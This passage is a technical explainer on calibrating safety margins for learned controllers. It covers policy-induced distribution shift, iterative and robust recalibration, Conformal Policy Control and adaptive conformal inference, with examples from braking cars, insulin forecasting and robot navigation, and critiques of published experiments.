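Adding a margin changes how the car drives, which can invalidate the data used to set the margin. Suppose a team calibrates on approaches driven without a margin. With the margin, the car brakes earlier and leaves more room in front, so other drivers cut in more often. Just after a cut-in, the network may still output the distance to the vehicle that used to be ahead, which is a large overestimate. If ordinary errors exceed the margin in 3% of approaches and cut-ins cause a miss in another 2%, the miss rate is 5%, as intended. If the extra room raises the misses caused by cut-ins to 8% of approaches, the total miss rate becomes 11%.

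This is policy-induced shift. Recalibrating on the new approaches gives a larger margin, which leaves even more room, so more cars cut in. The shift may also reduce prediction errors. For example, a cautious car may record smaller errors than a less cautious one because a pedestrian with plenty of space has no reason to swerve.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* gives an example in which adding the calibrated margin turns a safe system into one that always fails. The state x must not fall below zero. In the model, a positive input raises x, but in reality it lowers x. The old controller always applied an input of −0.3, so x rose in every run. Calibration on those runs gives a correct 90% bound of 1.34 on the size of the model's error. With that margin, a barrier controller applies a positive input of 0.84 to 1.34 at the start, which is meant to keep x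 above zero but pushes it below zero every time. The margin measures only the size of the model's errors under the old input, not their direction.

### Forecasts that get the effect of insulin backwards

A glucose forecaster trained on ordinary records can make the same kind of mistake. Insulin lowers glucose, but pumps give more of it when glucose is high or rising. Large doses therefore appear in the records alongside high glucose, and the forecaster may learn to predict that insulin raises glucose.

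Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, tested for this in a simulator. They trained forecasters on virtual adults whose pumps ran a version of Control-IQ, a commercial dosing algorithm. For 20 other virtual adults, they reran episodes with the same history and meals but different insulin, from no background insulin to four times the planned rate. Several forecasters predicted the wrong direction of the glucose change in more than 90% of these cases. Some predicted the effect of single large doses better but still often selected doses with a higher simulated glucose risk than the best available choice.

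A margin calibrated on the original records would be correct for the original pump but could fail badly for a controller that chose doses using the forecasts. For example, the dose filter of Liu and colleagues rejects a dose if the forecast falls too low. A reversed forecaster predicts higher glucose after larger doses, so larger doses would pass more easily. Recalibrating under the new controller would reveal larger errors and widen the margin, but the forecaster would still have the direction of the effect wrong. To learn the true effect, it needs data in which doses vary for reasons unrelated to glucose.

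Namazi and Shakeri tested forecasts, not a complete controller, so their results don't show how often such mistakes would harm a patient. In records from four clinical trials, the forecasters were worse at warning of lows that began soon after a meal or correction dose. With alarms set for about two false alarms per patient per day, they warned of 49.5% of these lows, compared with 67.6% of others.

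### Recalibrating until the margin stops moving

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate repeatedly:

1. Run the controller with the current margin, which is zero at first, and record a new batch of runs.
2. Calculate the margin q̂ that these runs require, scoring each run by its largest error.
3. Move part of the way towards it, to (1 − γ) × old margin + γq̂, where γ is between 0 and 1.
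4. Repeat until the margin hardly changes.

If the margin settles, the distribution of runs stops changing with it, and the calibration runs again represent the runs in use. Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges without smoothing (γ = 1) if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. One is how far the distribution of runs moves when the margin changes, and the other is how far the calibrated margin moves when the distribution changes.

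For the braking car, suppose that driving with a margin of r metres produces errors that require a margin of 1.4 + 0.5r metres. The first calibration gives 1.4 m, and the next rounds give 2.1, 2.45 and 2.63 m, approaching 2.8 m. Each of these margins is too small for the errors that driving with it produces. If each extra metre of margin raised the required margin by 1.2 m instead of 0.5 m, the margin would grow without limit.

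Smoothing helps only with some kinds of instability. If a wider margin reduces errors so sharply that each extra metre lowers the requirement by 1.5 m, the unsmoothed margin swings ever more widely between too large and too small. Setting γ = 0.5 makes it settle. But if each extra metre raises the requirement by more than a metre, no positive γ can stop the growth.

Binny and Dixit first simulated two vehicles with crossing paths, and only one vehicle used a margin. They allowed a miss rate of 15% and used 250 calibration runs per round. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

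| Round | Collisions | Missed predictions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no margin) | 42.5% | – | 57.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 16.6% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 12.25% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 12.35% | 96.5% |

The first margin was far too wide, probably because it was calibrated on close encounters that the margin then prevented. Errors were small under this cautious driving, so the second margin was too narrow and collisions returned. A single calibration with all 1,000 runs also avoided every collision, but the vehicle succeeded in only 90.5% of runs, partly because the two vehicles sometimes blocked each other. Recalibration therefore mostly reduced excess caution here.

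With three vehicles that all used margins, a single calibration was instead too optimistic, missing 40.4% of positions when the target was 10%. Four rounds of recalibration reduced misses to 11.0%, but the success rate stayed about the same, at 87.5% compared with 88.5% before. When the predictor was also retrained in every round, misses fell to 7.1% and the success rate rose to 97.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from better predictions.

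When Binny and Dixit continued recalibrating past the fourth round without retraining, the three-vehicle margins began to move again, so the margins had met the stopping rule without converging. A team using this method would need to run extra rounds after the margin appears to settle.

### Updates small enough for the margin to absorb

Repeated recalibration gives no guarantee until it converges, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a valid margin in every round. They use adversarially robust conformal prediction, which widens the margin by the largest amount a limited disturbance can add to the score. Here the disturbance is the team's own update to the controller.

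Suppose the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, meets the old controller and then the new one. If changing the car's planned inputs by at most d moves the pedestrian's path by at most bd, the prediction error also grows by at most bd. If the current runs require a margin of q, the next margin must therefore be at least q + bd.

But d depends on the next margin, because the margin determines the plan. Suppose that each metre of change in the margin changes the planned inputs by at most L, and let κ = bL. It is then enough that

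r_next ≥ q + κ |r_next − r|,

where r is the current margin. For κ below 1, the smallest solution is

- (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, so that the margin shrinks, and
- (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r, so that it grows.

In the cut-in example, κ is 0.5. With a cautious starting margin of 6 m, the runs require 4.4 m, but the rule reduces the margin only to 4.93 m. The next two rounds reduce it to 4.22 m and 3.75 m, again approaching 2.8 m. In each round, the margin is larger than the resulting driving requires.

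The method guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration runs of one round, that the next controller is safe with probability at least 1 − α. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to get this confidence, so a 10% miss rate with 95% confidence requires at least 150 runs in every round instead of 29. Because the confidence applies to each round separately, the 5% chances of a bad calibration could add up to 100% over 20 rounds.

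The margin has been proved to converge, apart from sampling error, if κ is below 1/3. This condition seems stricter than necessary, because the proof applies the worst case for a growing margin to every round. With exact quantiles, a step that increases the margin ends at or above the final value. Every later step shrinks the margin without passing that value and multiplies the remaining distance by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1.

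In the first experiment, a simulated car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it, but the predictor assumed the pedestrian would not react. With a 90% coverage target, the margin fell from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at or above the target. When the researchers simply installed each newly calibrated margin, coverage dropped almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered once the margin stabilised.

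In the second experiment, a quadcopter flew among five others. The margin shrank from 8 m to 3.82 m after one update and to about 1 m after five, although κ was 0.6. The quadcopter made better progress towards its goal, but it also avoided every collision under the simpler methods. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the others had learned to avoid collisions in training, so they hardly needed to react differently. The method calibrated a 90% margin for each of the five and used the largest. This doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for all five at once, although coverage in the tests was above 90%. Scoring each run by its largest error across all five would give the joint guarantee.

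*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, by the same researchers, applies the rule to errors in a learned model of the system's own motion. It covers barrier functions and control Lyapunov functions, which make a measure of distance from a target shrink over time. One test simulated a robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with κ = 0.3 and a 90% coverage target.

| Method | Final margin | Runs with all errors within the margin | Runs without a collision |
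|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrate once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate without an allowance | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Robust updates | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The margin clearly mattered, but the allowance for policy changes made no difference to collisions. The three margins differed by only 6% but their coverage differed greatly, so the largest errors in most runs must have been very similar. In the paper's other main test, balancing a pendulum, all three methods kept it stable in every run, compared with 36% of runs without a margin.

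### How strongly people react

The safety guarantee depends on the bound b on other people's reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for b, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the run. With the settings of their pedestrian simulation, and assuming the car and the pedestrian stay at least 0.8 m apart, the formula gives about 190. That value would allow a 0.1 m/s change in the car's speed to move the pedestrian 19 m within five seconds, which is impossible in the simulation. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest instead estimating the sensitivity from runs at several margins, which lowers the confidence somewhat. For a real car, this means either experimenting on real pedestrians or trusting a simulator's model of them.

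Cut-ins are a more basic difficulty because a driver might cut in when the gap is 30.0 m but not when it is 29.9 m. A tiny change by the car then changes the driver's path by several metres, so no useful b exists. Binny and Dixit's condition is easier to satisfy here because it concerns the distribution of runs. The share of drivers who cut in can increase smoothly with the gap, even though each driver makes a yes-or-no decision.

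Both methods also assume that the car's own plan changes smoothly with the margin. A planner violates this assumption if it passes an obstacle on the left with one margin but on the right with a slightly larger one.

### Capping how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

*Conformal Policy Control* needs no bound on people's reactions. A team may not know what an action will lead to, but it knows how likely each of its policies is to choose that action, because a policy here is a rule that gives every possible action a probability in each situation. The team can therefore use data from a policy known to be safe in place of data from a new one, after weighting each case by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken.

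The method limits this ratio to a cap β. In situation x, the capped policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

min(π_new(a | x), β π_safe(a | x)).

A very small cap gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

Suppose the safe policy brakes late in 10% of approaches and early in the rest, while a new, faster policy brakes late in 80%. The team has data from 1,000 approaches driven under the safe policy. Of the 100 with late braking, 10 ended in an unacceptably hard stop, as did 9 of the 900 with early braking. The team accepts such stops in at most 5% of approaches.

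With β = 2, the terms for late braking, min(0.8, 2 × 0.1), and early braking, min(0.2, 2 × 0.9), both equal 0.2, so the car would brake late half the time. The estimated rate of hard stops would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%, which is too high. A cap of 1.6 would make the estimate exactly 5%. As in ordinary conformal risk control, however, the calculation must also include the new case and assume the worst possible outcome for it, here with the largest weight any action can have. This lowers the cap to about 1.34, and the car brakes late in 40% of approaches.

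The controller applies the cap by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, βπ_safe/π_new); otherwise, it draws again. In the example, it always accepts early braking and accepts late braking 17% of the time, so it needs about three draws per decision. If the cap is small, drawing from the safe policy is more efficient.

### Searching upwards from the safe policy

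The expected loss may not always rise with the cap. A slightly higher cap may admit some risky actions, and a much higher cap may replace them with safer ones. So, as with margins whose loss can fall and then rise, choosing the largest cap with an acceptable estimated loss could select one that looked safe only by luck.

*Conformal Policy Control* therefore tests caps from the smallest upwards and uses the last one before the first failure. A cap passes if the weighted average of the calibration losses, plus the allowance for the new case, is at most α. With ordinary margins, the same procedure starts at the widest margin and narrows it, stopping just before the first failure. This gives the same result as using the running worst case of the average loss.

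The new guarantee holds at any sample size, not just for large samples, but with an extra term. For ordinary margins, the expected loss is at most α + Kε. K limits how fast each loss changes with the margin, and ε is the average change in the chosen margin when one calibration case replaces another. For policies, the limit is

α + max(α, B − α) ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε now measures the relative change in the cap.

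The version for policies has an important advantage for crashes because it allows the loss to jump. It only requires the action probabilities to change smoothly, which the cap ensures.

The stability term can still be large. In the braking example, removing one of the ten hard stops after late braking would raise the cap by about a fifth, from 1.34 to 1.6. When a few bad outcomes determine the cap, a team can't assume that ε is negligible.

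### Three experiments without a physical controller

The first experiment, which involved no change of policy, tested the search rule on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. The researchers divided the answers into claims and removed those with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false, which can rise or fall as the threshold becomes stricter. Over 25 random splits of the data, the rule kept the average loss within every limit they tried. It retained at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test and a method that uses the running worst case of each loss.

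In the second experiment, a policy chose which records a regression model should learn from next. The researchers marked records as forbidden if they departed from the main pattern in the data. On three datasets, the capped policy kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% limit while the model's predictions improved. In some cases, the model became more accurate than with the uncapped policy. One dataset, Robot Arm Kinematics, is a table of records, and the experiment did not use a physical robot.

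The third experiment used a small language model to propose sequences of 32 symbols, scored by an artificial function that imitates protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the function's rules. The cap controlled this rate, and limits above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such high limits are useful when a failure only wastes one evaluation, but they would be far too high for collisions.

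The experiments with policies also did not use the exact weights in the theorem, which require too much computation. Instead, the researchers treated all earlier policies as a single mixture and estimated the largest weight from samples. The good results are encouraging, but the proof doesn't cover these approximations.

The method is also harder to apply to a car. Many controllers always choose the same action in the same state, so the probability ratio is either zero or infinite. A team could add some randomness to the braking force, but only where every likely force is safe. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of situations stays the same, but each braking decision changes the next gap. Treating a whole approach as one action avoids this problem, but the ratios for the individual braking actions then multiply. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely to choose each of 50 actions,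 the ratio for the approach is about 9,100, and a single case could outweigh all the others.

### What each method needs

| Method | Starting point | Required knowledge | New runs | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated recalibration | A place where collisions do no harm | Evidence that reactions are weak enough for the margin to settle | A batch every round | After convergence |
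| Robust updates | A margin known to be safe | An upper limit on how strongly others react | A batch every round | Every round |
| *Conformal Policy Control* | A policy whose risk is within the limit | The action probabilities of every policy | None before the first update, if data from the safe policy exist | Every update, apart from the stability term |

For the braking car, repeated recalibration is useful in a simulator, where it can show whether the margin settles. On the road, robust updates are easier to apply than *Conformal Policy Control*, because an ordinary braking controller has no action probabilities. But they assume a limit on how strongly other drivers react, and cut-ins make that limit hard to justify. A team could instead start with a wide margin, reduce it in small steps, and compare the errors before and after each step. This gives no formal guarantee for the next step,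 but it would show how strongly drivers had reacted so far.

For insulin, *Conformal Policy Control* may fit better, since a pump could vary its doses slightly at random within a range that clinicians consider safe. The known dose probabilities would make the weighting possible, and the random variation would help a forecaster learn which way insulin moves glucose, but the data would support only doses within that range.

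Reactions to the controller can also take longer to appear than any round of testing lasts. Drivers may need months to learn that a certain make of car always leaves room, and then cut in more often even though the car's behaviour hasn't changed. No method can detect this from runs collected in the first week.

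## Adjusting the margin during operation

Drivers who gradually learn to cut in can make a margin too small months after a team has finished testing. A controller that keeps comparing its predictions with what happens can correct the margin while it operates. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, gave a simple rule for this, which makes no assumption about how the data change. It replaces the fixed target α with a working level α_t and repeats three steps:

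1. Take the margin from the past scores as usual, but with α_t in place of α. If α_t is below zero, the margin is infinite. If it is above 1, the bound is so tight that every case is a miss.
2. Observe the true value, and set miss_t to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.
3. Update the level to α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t), where γ is a small step size.

The level drops after a miss, which widens the margin, and rises slightly after any other step, which narrows the margin. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the step size Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the level by 0.00475 and any other step raises it by 0.00025, so one miss offsets 19 steps without a miss. Zhou and colleagues use this rule in their barrier-function controllers.

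### Why the misses average out

Adding up the updates over T steps gives

α_(T+1) = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses),

and therefore

miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT).

The level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below zero the margin is infinite, so no miss can occur and the next update raises the level. Because one update changes it by less than γ, it never falls below −γ. By the same reasoning, it never rises above 1 + γ. Hence

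|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

The argument involves no probability. It holds for every sequence of errors, even one that an adversary chose.

The bound is weak early on. With γ = 0.005 and α_1 = α = 0.05, it permits a deviation of 0.955/5, or about 0.19, after 1,000 steps, which would allow a miss rate of 24%. The permitted deviation is this large because the bound also covers having too few misses, which is harmless. Since the level never falls below −γ, the number of misses exceeds αT by at most (α_1 + γ)/γ, which is 11, so the car can have at most 61 misses in the first 1,000 steps, or 6.1%.

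Eleven extra misses can still cause a crash. Suppose the car has recorded 1,000 overestimates on dry roads, none above 1.5 m, and then enters rain in which every overestimate is about 11 m. The margin stays at or below 1.5 m until the ninth miss, because the large errors are a tiny share of the record. At ten steps a second and 25 m/s, the car has travelled about 22 m by then.

With a step size of 0.05, the margin would become infinite after two misses, but it would then stay infinite for almost two seconds. In ordinary driving, each miss would also push the margin almost to the largest error on record. Gibbs and Candès describe choosing the step size γ as a trade-off between adaptability and stability, and in their theory larger steps are better when conditions change faster.

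### What an average over time allows

Ordinary conformal prediction limits the probability of a miss on each new case, if the cases are exchangeable. The adaptive rule drops that assumption but limits only the share of misses over a long period, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls a weaker guarantee. A 5% miss rate over 10,000 steps allows 500 misses, and at ten steps a second, those misses could all occur in one 50-second stretch. A controller that ignored the data, using an infinite margin on 19 of every 20 steps and no margin on the other, would satisfy the same guarantee.

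The update rule limits how many misses can occur in a row. With γ = 0.005, the limit is 211 misses, or 21 seconds. A run that long can begin only when the level is near 1, and rising there from 0.05 takes at least 3,800 steps.

A one-sided score makes such a climb more likely. On an easy motorway, a network that never overestimates the gap has a score of zero at every step. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* uses a one-sided score and sets the margin to zero when the level exceeds 1, instead of forcing a miss. That is sensible, but it lets the level rise without limit. With the car's settings, an hour without a miss would raise the level to about 9, and bringing it back down to 1 would take almost 1,700 consecutive misses, or nearly three minutes. Control engineers call this build-up windup.

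A simple remedy is to cap the level at α. The limit on extra misses still holds, because the cap can only lower the level, and it now applies from any starting point. Any stretch of W steps contains at most 0.05W + 11 misses, and at most 11 misses can be consecutive. However, the controller will be somewhat more cautious than necessary when the predictions improve.

Gibbs and Candès tested the uncapped rule on forecasts of stock market volatility, with a 90% coverage target. Of the 12 stocks they examined, they show four for which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each day independently had a 10% chance of a miss. However, coverage can be close to the target over two years despite a disastrous week, and an investor who survives a bad day can use its outcome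 to adjust the next forecast.

### What it costs when nothing changes

A designer rarely knows in advance whether conditions will shift. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, calculate what a designer loses by protecting against arbitrary shifts if the data turn out to be independent draws from one distribution. They require the miss rate after T steps to be within κ/Tᵇ of α, for every T and every possible sequence of data. A larger b makes the requirement stricter.

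They compare each method with an ideal margin, set by someone who knows the error distribution, and count the steps on which one misses and the other doesn't. In the worst case over error distributions, the smallest expected count that any method can achieve grows in proportion to

T^max(1/2, b).

The long-run requirement therefore determines the growth rate only when b exceeds 1/2. For smaller b, learning the error distribution already contributes a term of order √T, so the requirement does not change the rate.

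This happens because even the ideal margin misses at random. With a 5% miss rate, the number of misses in 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 22, so a method that must keep the total within 11 of the expected 500 has to depart from the ideal margin repeatedly. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size corresponds to b = 1, so these departures make up a steady share of all steps, however long the car drives.

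Gui and colleagues show that a different method achieves the best possible growth rate for the number of disagreements. It uses the ordinary conformal margin unless the next outcome could break the long-run limit. If a miss would make the total number of misses too high, it uses an infinite margin, and if a success would leave that total too low, it forces a miss. With adaptive conformal inference and gradually shrinking steps, the number of disagreements grows faster, as T^((1+b)/2). For b = 1/2 and a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 disagreements instead of 1,000. The adaptive rule also accumulated disagreements faster in simulations of 250,000 steps.

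A safety designer doesn't need to force misses, which would be absurd in a car. Gui and colleagues extend the result to separate limits on too many and too few misses, and the looser of the two determines the growth rate. A strict limit on extra misses alone therefore adds nothing to the √T penalty for learning. In practice, though, enforcing that limit can require infinite margins, and each one makes the car brake as hard as possible.

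### Tuning the controller's caution directly

An error in predicting a distant pedestrian's path widens the margin just as much as an error for someone in front of the car. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid this by adjusting the decisions instead of the prediction margin. A variable λ controls how aggressive the controller is. After each decision, the controller observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and applies the update

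λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the acceptable average loss and η is the learning rate.

An infinite margin always prevents a miss, but there may be no setting of λ that prevents a loss immediately. For example, a car that is already too close needs time to back off. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume that the controller is "eventually safe", meaning that there is a value λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever happens around the controller.

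The proof again adds up the updates, which gives

average loss = ε + (λ_1 − λ_(T+1)) / (ηT).

It remains to show that λ can't fall indefinitely. Each update lowers it by less than η, so λ would have to spend K steps below λ_safe before it could drop below λ_safe − Kη. Over those K steps the average loss is at most ε, so the updates together can't have lowered λ. It must already have been below λ_safe − Kη at the start of them, which contradicts the assumption that this was its first time there. If λ starts no lower than λ_safe − η, then for every T ≥ K,

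average loss ≤ ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K) / T.

For a braking car, K can be large. Stopping from 25 m/s at 8 m/s² takes about 31 steps. If each of those steps has a loss of 1, the average falls to 5% only after 620 steps, or about a minute. The condition must also hold however other people behave, and no controller can prevent someone from driving into a stopped car. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that determining whether a safe decision exists requires knowledge of the application.

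They tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a crowded area in one video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead recordings of a university campus. The variable controlled how strongly the planner avoided predicted pedestrian positions, and the target was to keep the robot an average of at least 2 m from the nearest person.

| Planner | Learning rate | Time to goal | Smallest distance | Collision |
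|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | – | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Adaptive conformal margins | 0, 0.01 and 0.1 | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | Yes, in all three |
| Directly tuned caution | 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Directly tuned caution | 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | No |
| Directly tuned caution | 500 | 17.3 s | 1.12 m | No |
| Directly tuned caution | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | No |
| Fixed high caution | – | Never | 2.27 m | No |

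At a learning rate of 50, the robot became cautious too slowly and collided with someone. Lekeufack and colleagues say the robot had collisions when using adaptive margins because the margins sometimes grew too slowly and sometimes grew so large that it stood still and pedestrians walked into it. Live pedestrians would probably have walked around it, but these came from a recording and couldn't react.

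The guarantee doesn't account for the difference between safe and unsafe runs. The planner that ignored people met the 2 m target, with an average distance of 4.06 m, but still hit someone. The run with a learning rate of 50 also met the target, with an average of 3.30 m. Direct tuning helped in this test by making the planner react quickly to nearby people, but one run per setting is too few to establish how often it would fail.

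The method is better suited to another of the paper's simulations, in which a factory robot grasps items from a conveyor belt and the controller sets the belt's speed. A failed grasp loses one item, and the controller can learn from the failure before the next item arrives. The share of failed grasps stayed within the 5% limit on average over 1,000 runs.

### Weighting misses by their severity

Adaptive conformal inference widens the margin by the same rule whether a miss is slight or disastrous. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes the response depend on severity. Its controller predicts a number h for the next state, where h is non-negative if the state is acceptable. For the braking car, h could again be the gap minus the stopping distance. The controller allows an action only if the predicted h is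 at least as large as the margin. If the true h is negative, the violation has a cost c between 0 and 1 that grows with its severity.

The update replaces the miss indicator with

L = miss × (1 + βc),

where β sets how much severity matters. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and β = 100, a harmless miss lowers the level by 0.009. A miss with a cost of 0.05 lowers it by 0.059, and one with the maximum cost lowers it by 1.009, which is enough to trigger the largest possible margin from any level. Each step without a miss raises the level by only 0.001.

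Two bounds follow:

1. By the same summation as before, the average of L converges to α.
2. The controller acts only if the predicted h is at least the margin. If the true h is then negative, the prediction error must exceed the margin, so every violation is also a miss. The long-run frequency of violations is therefore at most α.
3. Each violation adds βc to L, so β times the average cost is also at most α. The average cost is therefore at most α/β.

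A designer can choose α to limit how often violations occur, then choose β to limit their average cost. With α = 0.1 and β = 100, the limits are a frequency of 10% and an average cost of 0.001. The two can't both reach their limits in the long run, because the violation frequency plus β times the average cost can't exceed α.

Step 2 depends on feasibility, meaning the controller can always find an action whose predicted h is at least the margin. Wu and colleagues say that a recovery policy such as emergency braking or hovering can ensure this. But emergency braking isn't enough for a car that is already too close. If the car correctly predicts an unavoidable violation, there is no miss, so L is zero however severe the violation is, and the update wrongly narrows the margin. Counting the violation in L even without a miss would prevent this, but it would not restore the bounds. The theorems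 list only bounded errors and bounded costs as conditions, but their proofs also use feasibility.

The researchers tested the method on a version of Mountain Car with changing dynamics and limits on speed and position. The task rewarded high speed, which conflicted with the limits. The table shows four of the results from runs of 10,000 steps. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Method | α | Steps in violation | Average cost | Task score (× 1,000) |
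|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

At α = 0.1, the cost-aware method reduced violations from 5.98% to 1.53% with a somewhat worse task score. Wu and colleagues conclude that it protects better than the standard method. But the standard method at α = 0.01 had fewer violations, a lower average cost and a better task score than the cost-aware method at α = 0.1. It also beat the cost-aware method at α = 0.2 and 0.3 on all three measures.

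The shared budget explains most of this. At α = 0.1, the cost term used about 0.079, which left only about 0.02 for misses, so the cost-aware method in effect had a much stricter miss target than the standard method. A fair comparison would adjust α until both methods had the same task score, then compare violations and costs. These results came from a single random seed. A separate comparison used ten seeds on four benchmarks, but it also gave every method the same α.

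Severity weighting still has a theoretical advantage. Because no violation has a cost above 1, the standard method could guarantee an average cost of at most 0.001 by setting α = 0.001, but it would then have to limit harmless misses as strictly as dangerous ones. The cost-aware rule can allow more harmless misses.

Wu and colleagues weaken this advantage by using the absolute prediction error as the score, so errors on the cautious side also use up the budget. Their proof uses only errors in the dangerous direction, so a one-sided score would give the same bounds.

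### When the first miss could be fatal

These rules respond to an error only after it happens, which is too late if the error causes a crash. An average over 10,000 steps is also meaningless if the run ends at the first failure. The usual reply is that controllers can learn from less serious events, and most misses are less serious because the car usually has room to spare.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* takes this approach. It counts overestimates of a learned safety value, describes its guarantee as "soft", and uses early violations as feedback to make the filter more cautious. In a simulated navigation task with α = 0.1, the value indicated danger on 20 of 1,000 steps, compared with 140 for a filter with a fixed threshold. The car reached 0.8 goals per run, compared with 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 with no filter. However, the test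 measured danger with the same learned function whose errors the method has to correct.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, identify a related weakness in the feedback. The filter compares its safety estimate with a later estimate from the same model, and the two can agree even if both are wrong. Cao and Bansal instead compare the model's prediction of the next state with the state it infers from the next camera image. In their simulation, a car moved 1.5 times as fast on a slippery patch as it had in training. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the patch, and their filter steered it away from an obstacle. With the earlier filters they tested, the car hit the obstacle.

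The filter starts with its largest margin and reduces it as observations accumulate, which helps with the weak early guarantee. But the largest margin is finite and comes from conformal calibration on whole trajectories. The theorem therefore applies only if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which it isn't when the car meets a new kind of slippery patch.

Near misses happen more often than crashes, so they provide more frequent feedback. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that its main simulation produced no collisions. After the researchers weakened the robot's obstacle avoidance in a quarter of the runs, 3.93% of time steps were near misses and 0.06% were collisions, a ratio of about 65 to one. For the same reason, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary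 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses closeness to other vehicles as its safety cost in simulated highway merging.

Counting near misses as failures would make a controller more cautious than its stated target requires. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a controller that updates its margin when the system enters a buffer zone just inside the safety limit. To offset the extra caution, it corrects its target for the estimated probability of being in that zone. If the correction is exact, the effect of near misses on the margin cancels out on average, so the margin's long-run level still depends on real violations, which the system rarely observes.

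*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) applies Conformal Decision Theory to a barrier constraint. The loss measures how much looser or stricter the constraint was than it would have been with perfect predictions. Every observation therefore provides feedback, and the controller can adapt even when nothing has gone wrong. In one pedestrian video, the robot was in collision for 13 frames without learning, 6 with a learning rate of 0.1, and 2 or 3 with a rate of 1. At higher rates, the constraints sometimes became impossible to satisfy, so a designer can't rely on raising the rate to eliminate collisions.

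All these methods rely on warnings that come before a crash and share its cause. Such warnings are plausible for an ageing camera, whose errors grow over weeks, but much less so for a sudden cut-in or the first heavy rain. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by comparing a predicted change in conditions with the system's measured capacity to recover. If the change is too fast for the system to recover, the paper treats ordinary adaptation as unsafe and calls for stronger measures, such as tighter constraints.

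The braking car could do something similar with a rain sensor, slowing down when the rain is heavier than in any calibration case instead of waiting for nine misses. For slower changes, it could start from the offline margin and let the online rule only widen it. This would sacrifice some efficiency, but a long run of easy driving could never shrink the margin below the one the car's designers had tested.

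## Testing the calibrated controller on fresh runs

The complete controller needs its own test, on runs that the team did not use for training, calibration or choosing between versions, because a car can crash even when its margin has the intended coverage. The planner may find no permitted action, the backup policy may be poor, or other drivers may respond to the car's earlier braking. In the highway simulation by Tabbara and colleagues, the filter with the largest margin had violations in 11 of 50 trials.

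Each run counts once, however many steps it contains. Before the test, the team defines a failure, such as a collision at any point in the run, and sets the number of runs.

The runs must also be independent. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for controllers that a buyer can operate but not inspect, in which every run restarts the simulator from a newly drawn state with new random noise. Independence is harder to arrange on a road. If a team drives 20 runs a day for 50 days, and the weather makes all of a day's runs succeed or fail together, the 1,000 runs carry only as much information as 50 independent ones.

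### An exact limit on the failure rate

Suppose the controller fails with probability p in each run, and the team sees k failures in n runs. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of p for which

P(k or fewer failures in n runs) = δ.

If p were any higher, the probability of seeing so few failures would be below δ. The limit falls below the true failure rate in at most a fraction δ of tests, so δ = 0.05 gives a 95% limit.

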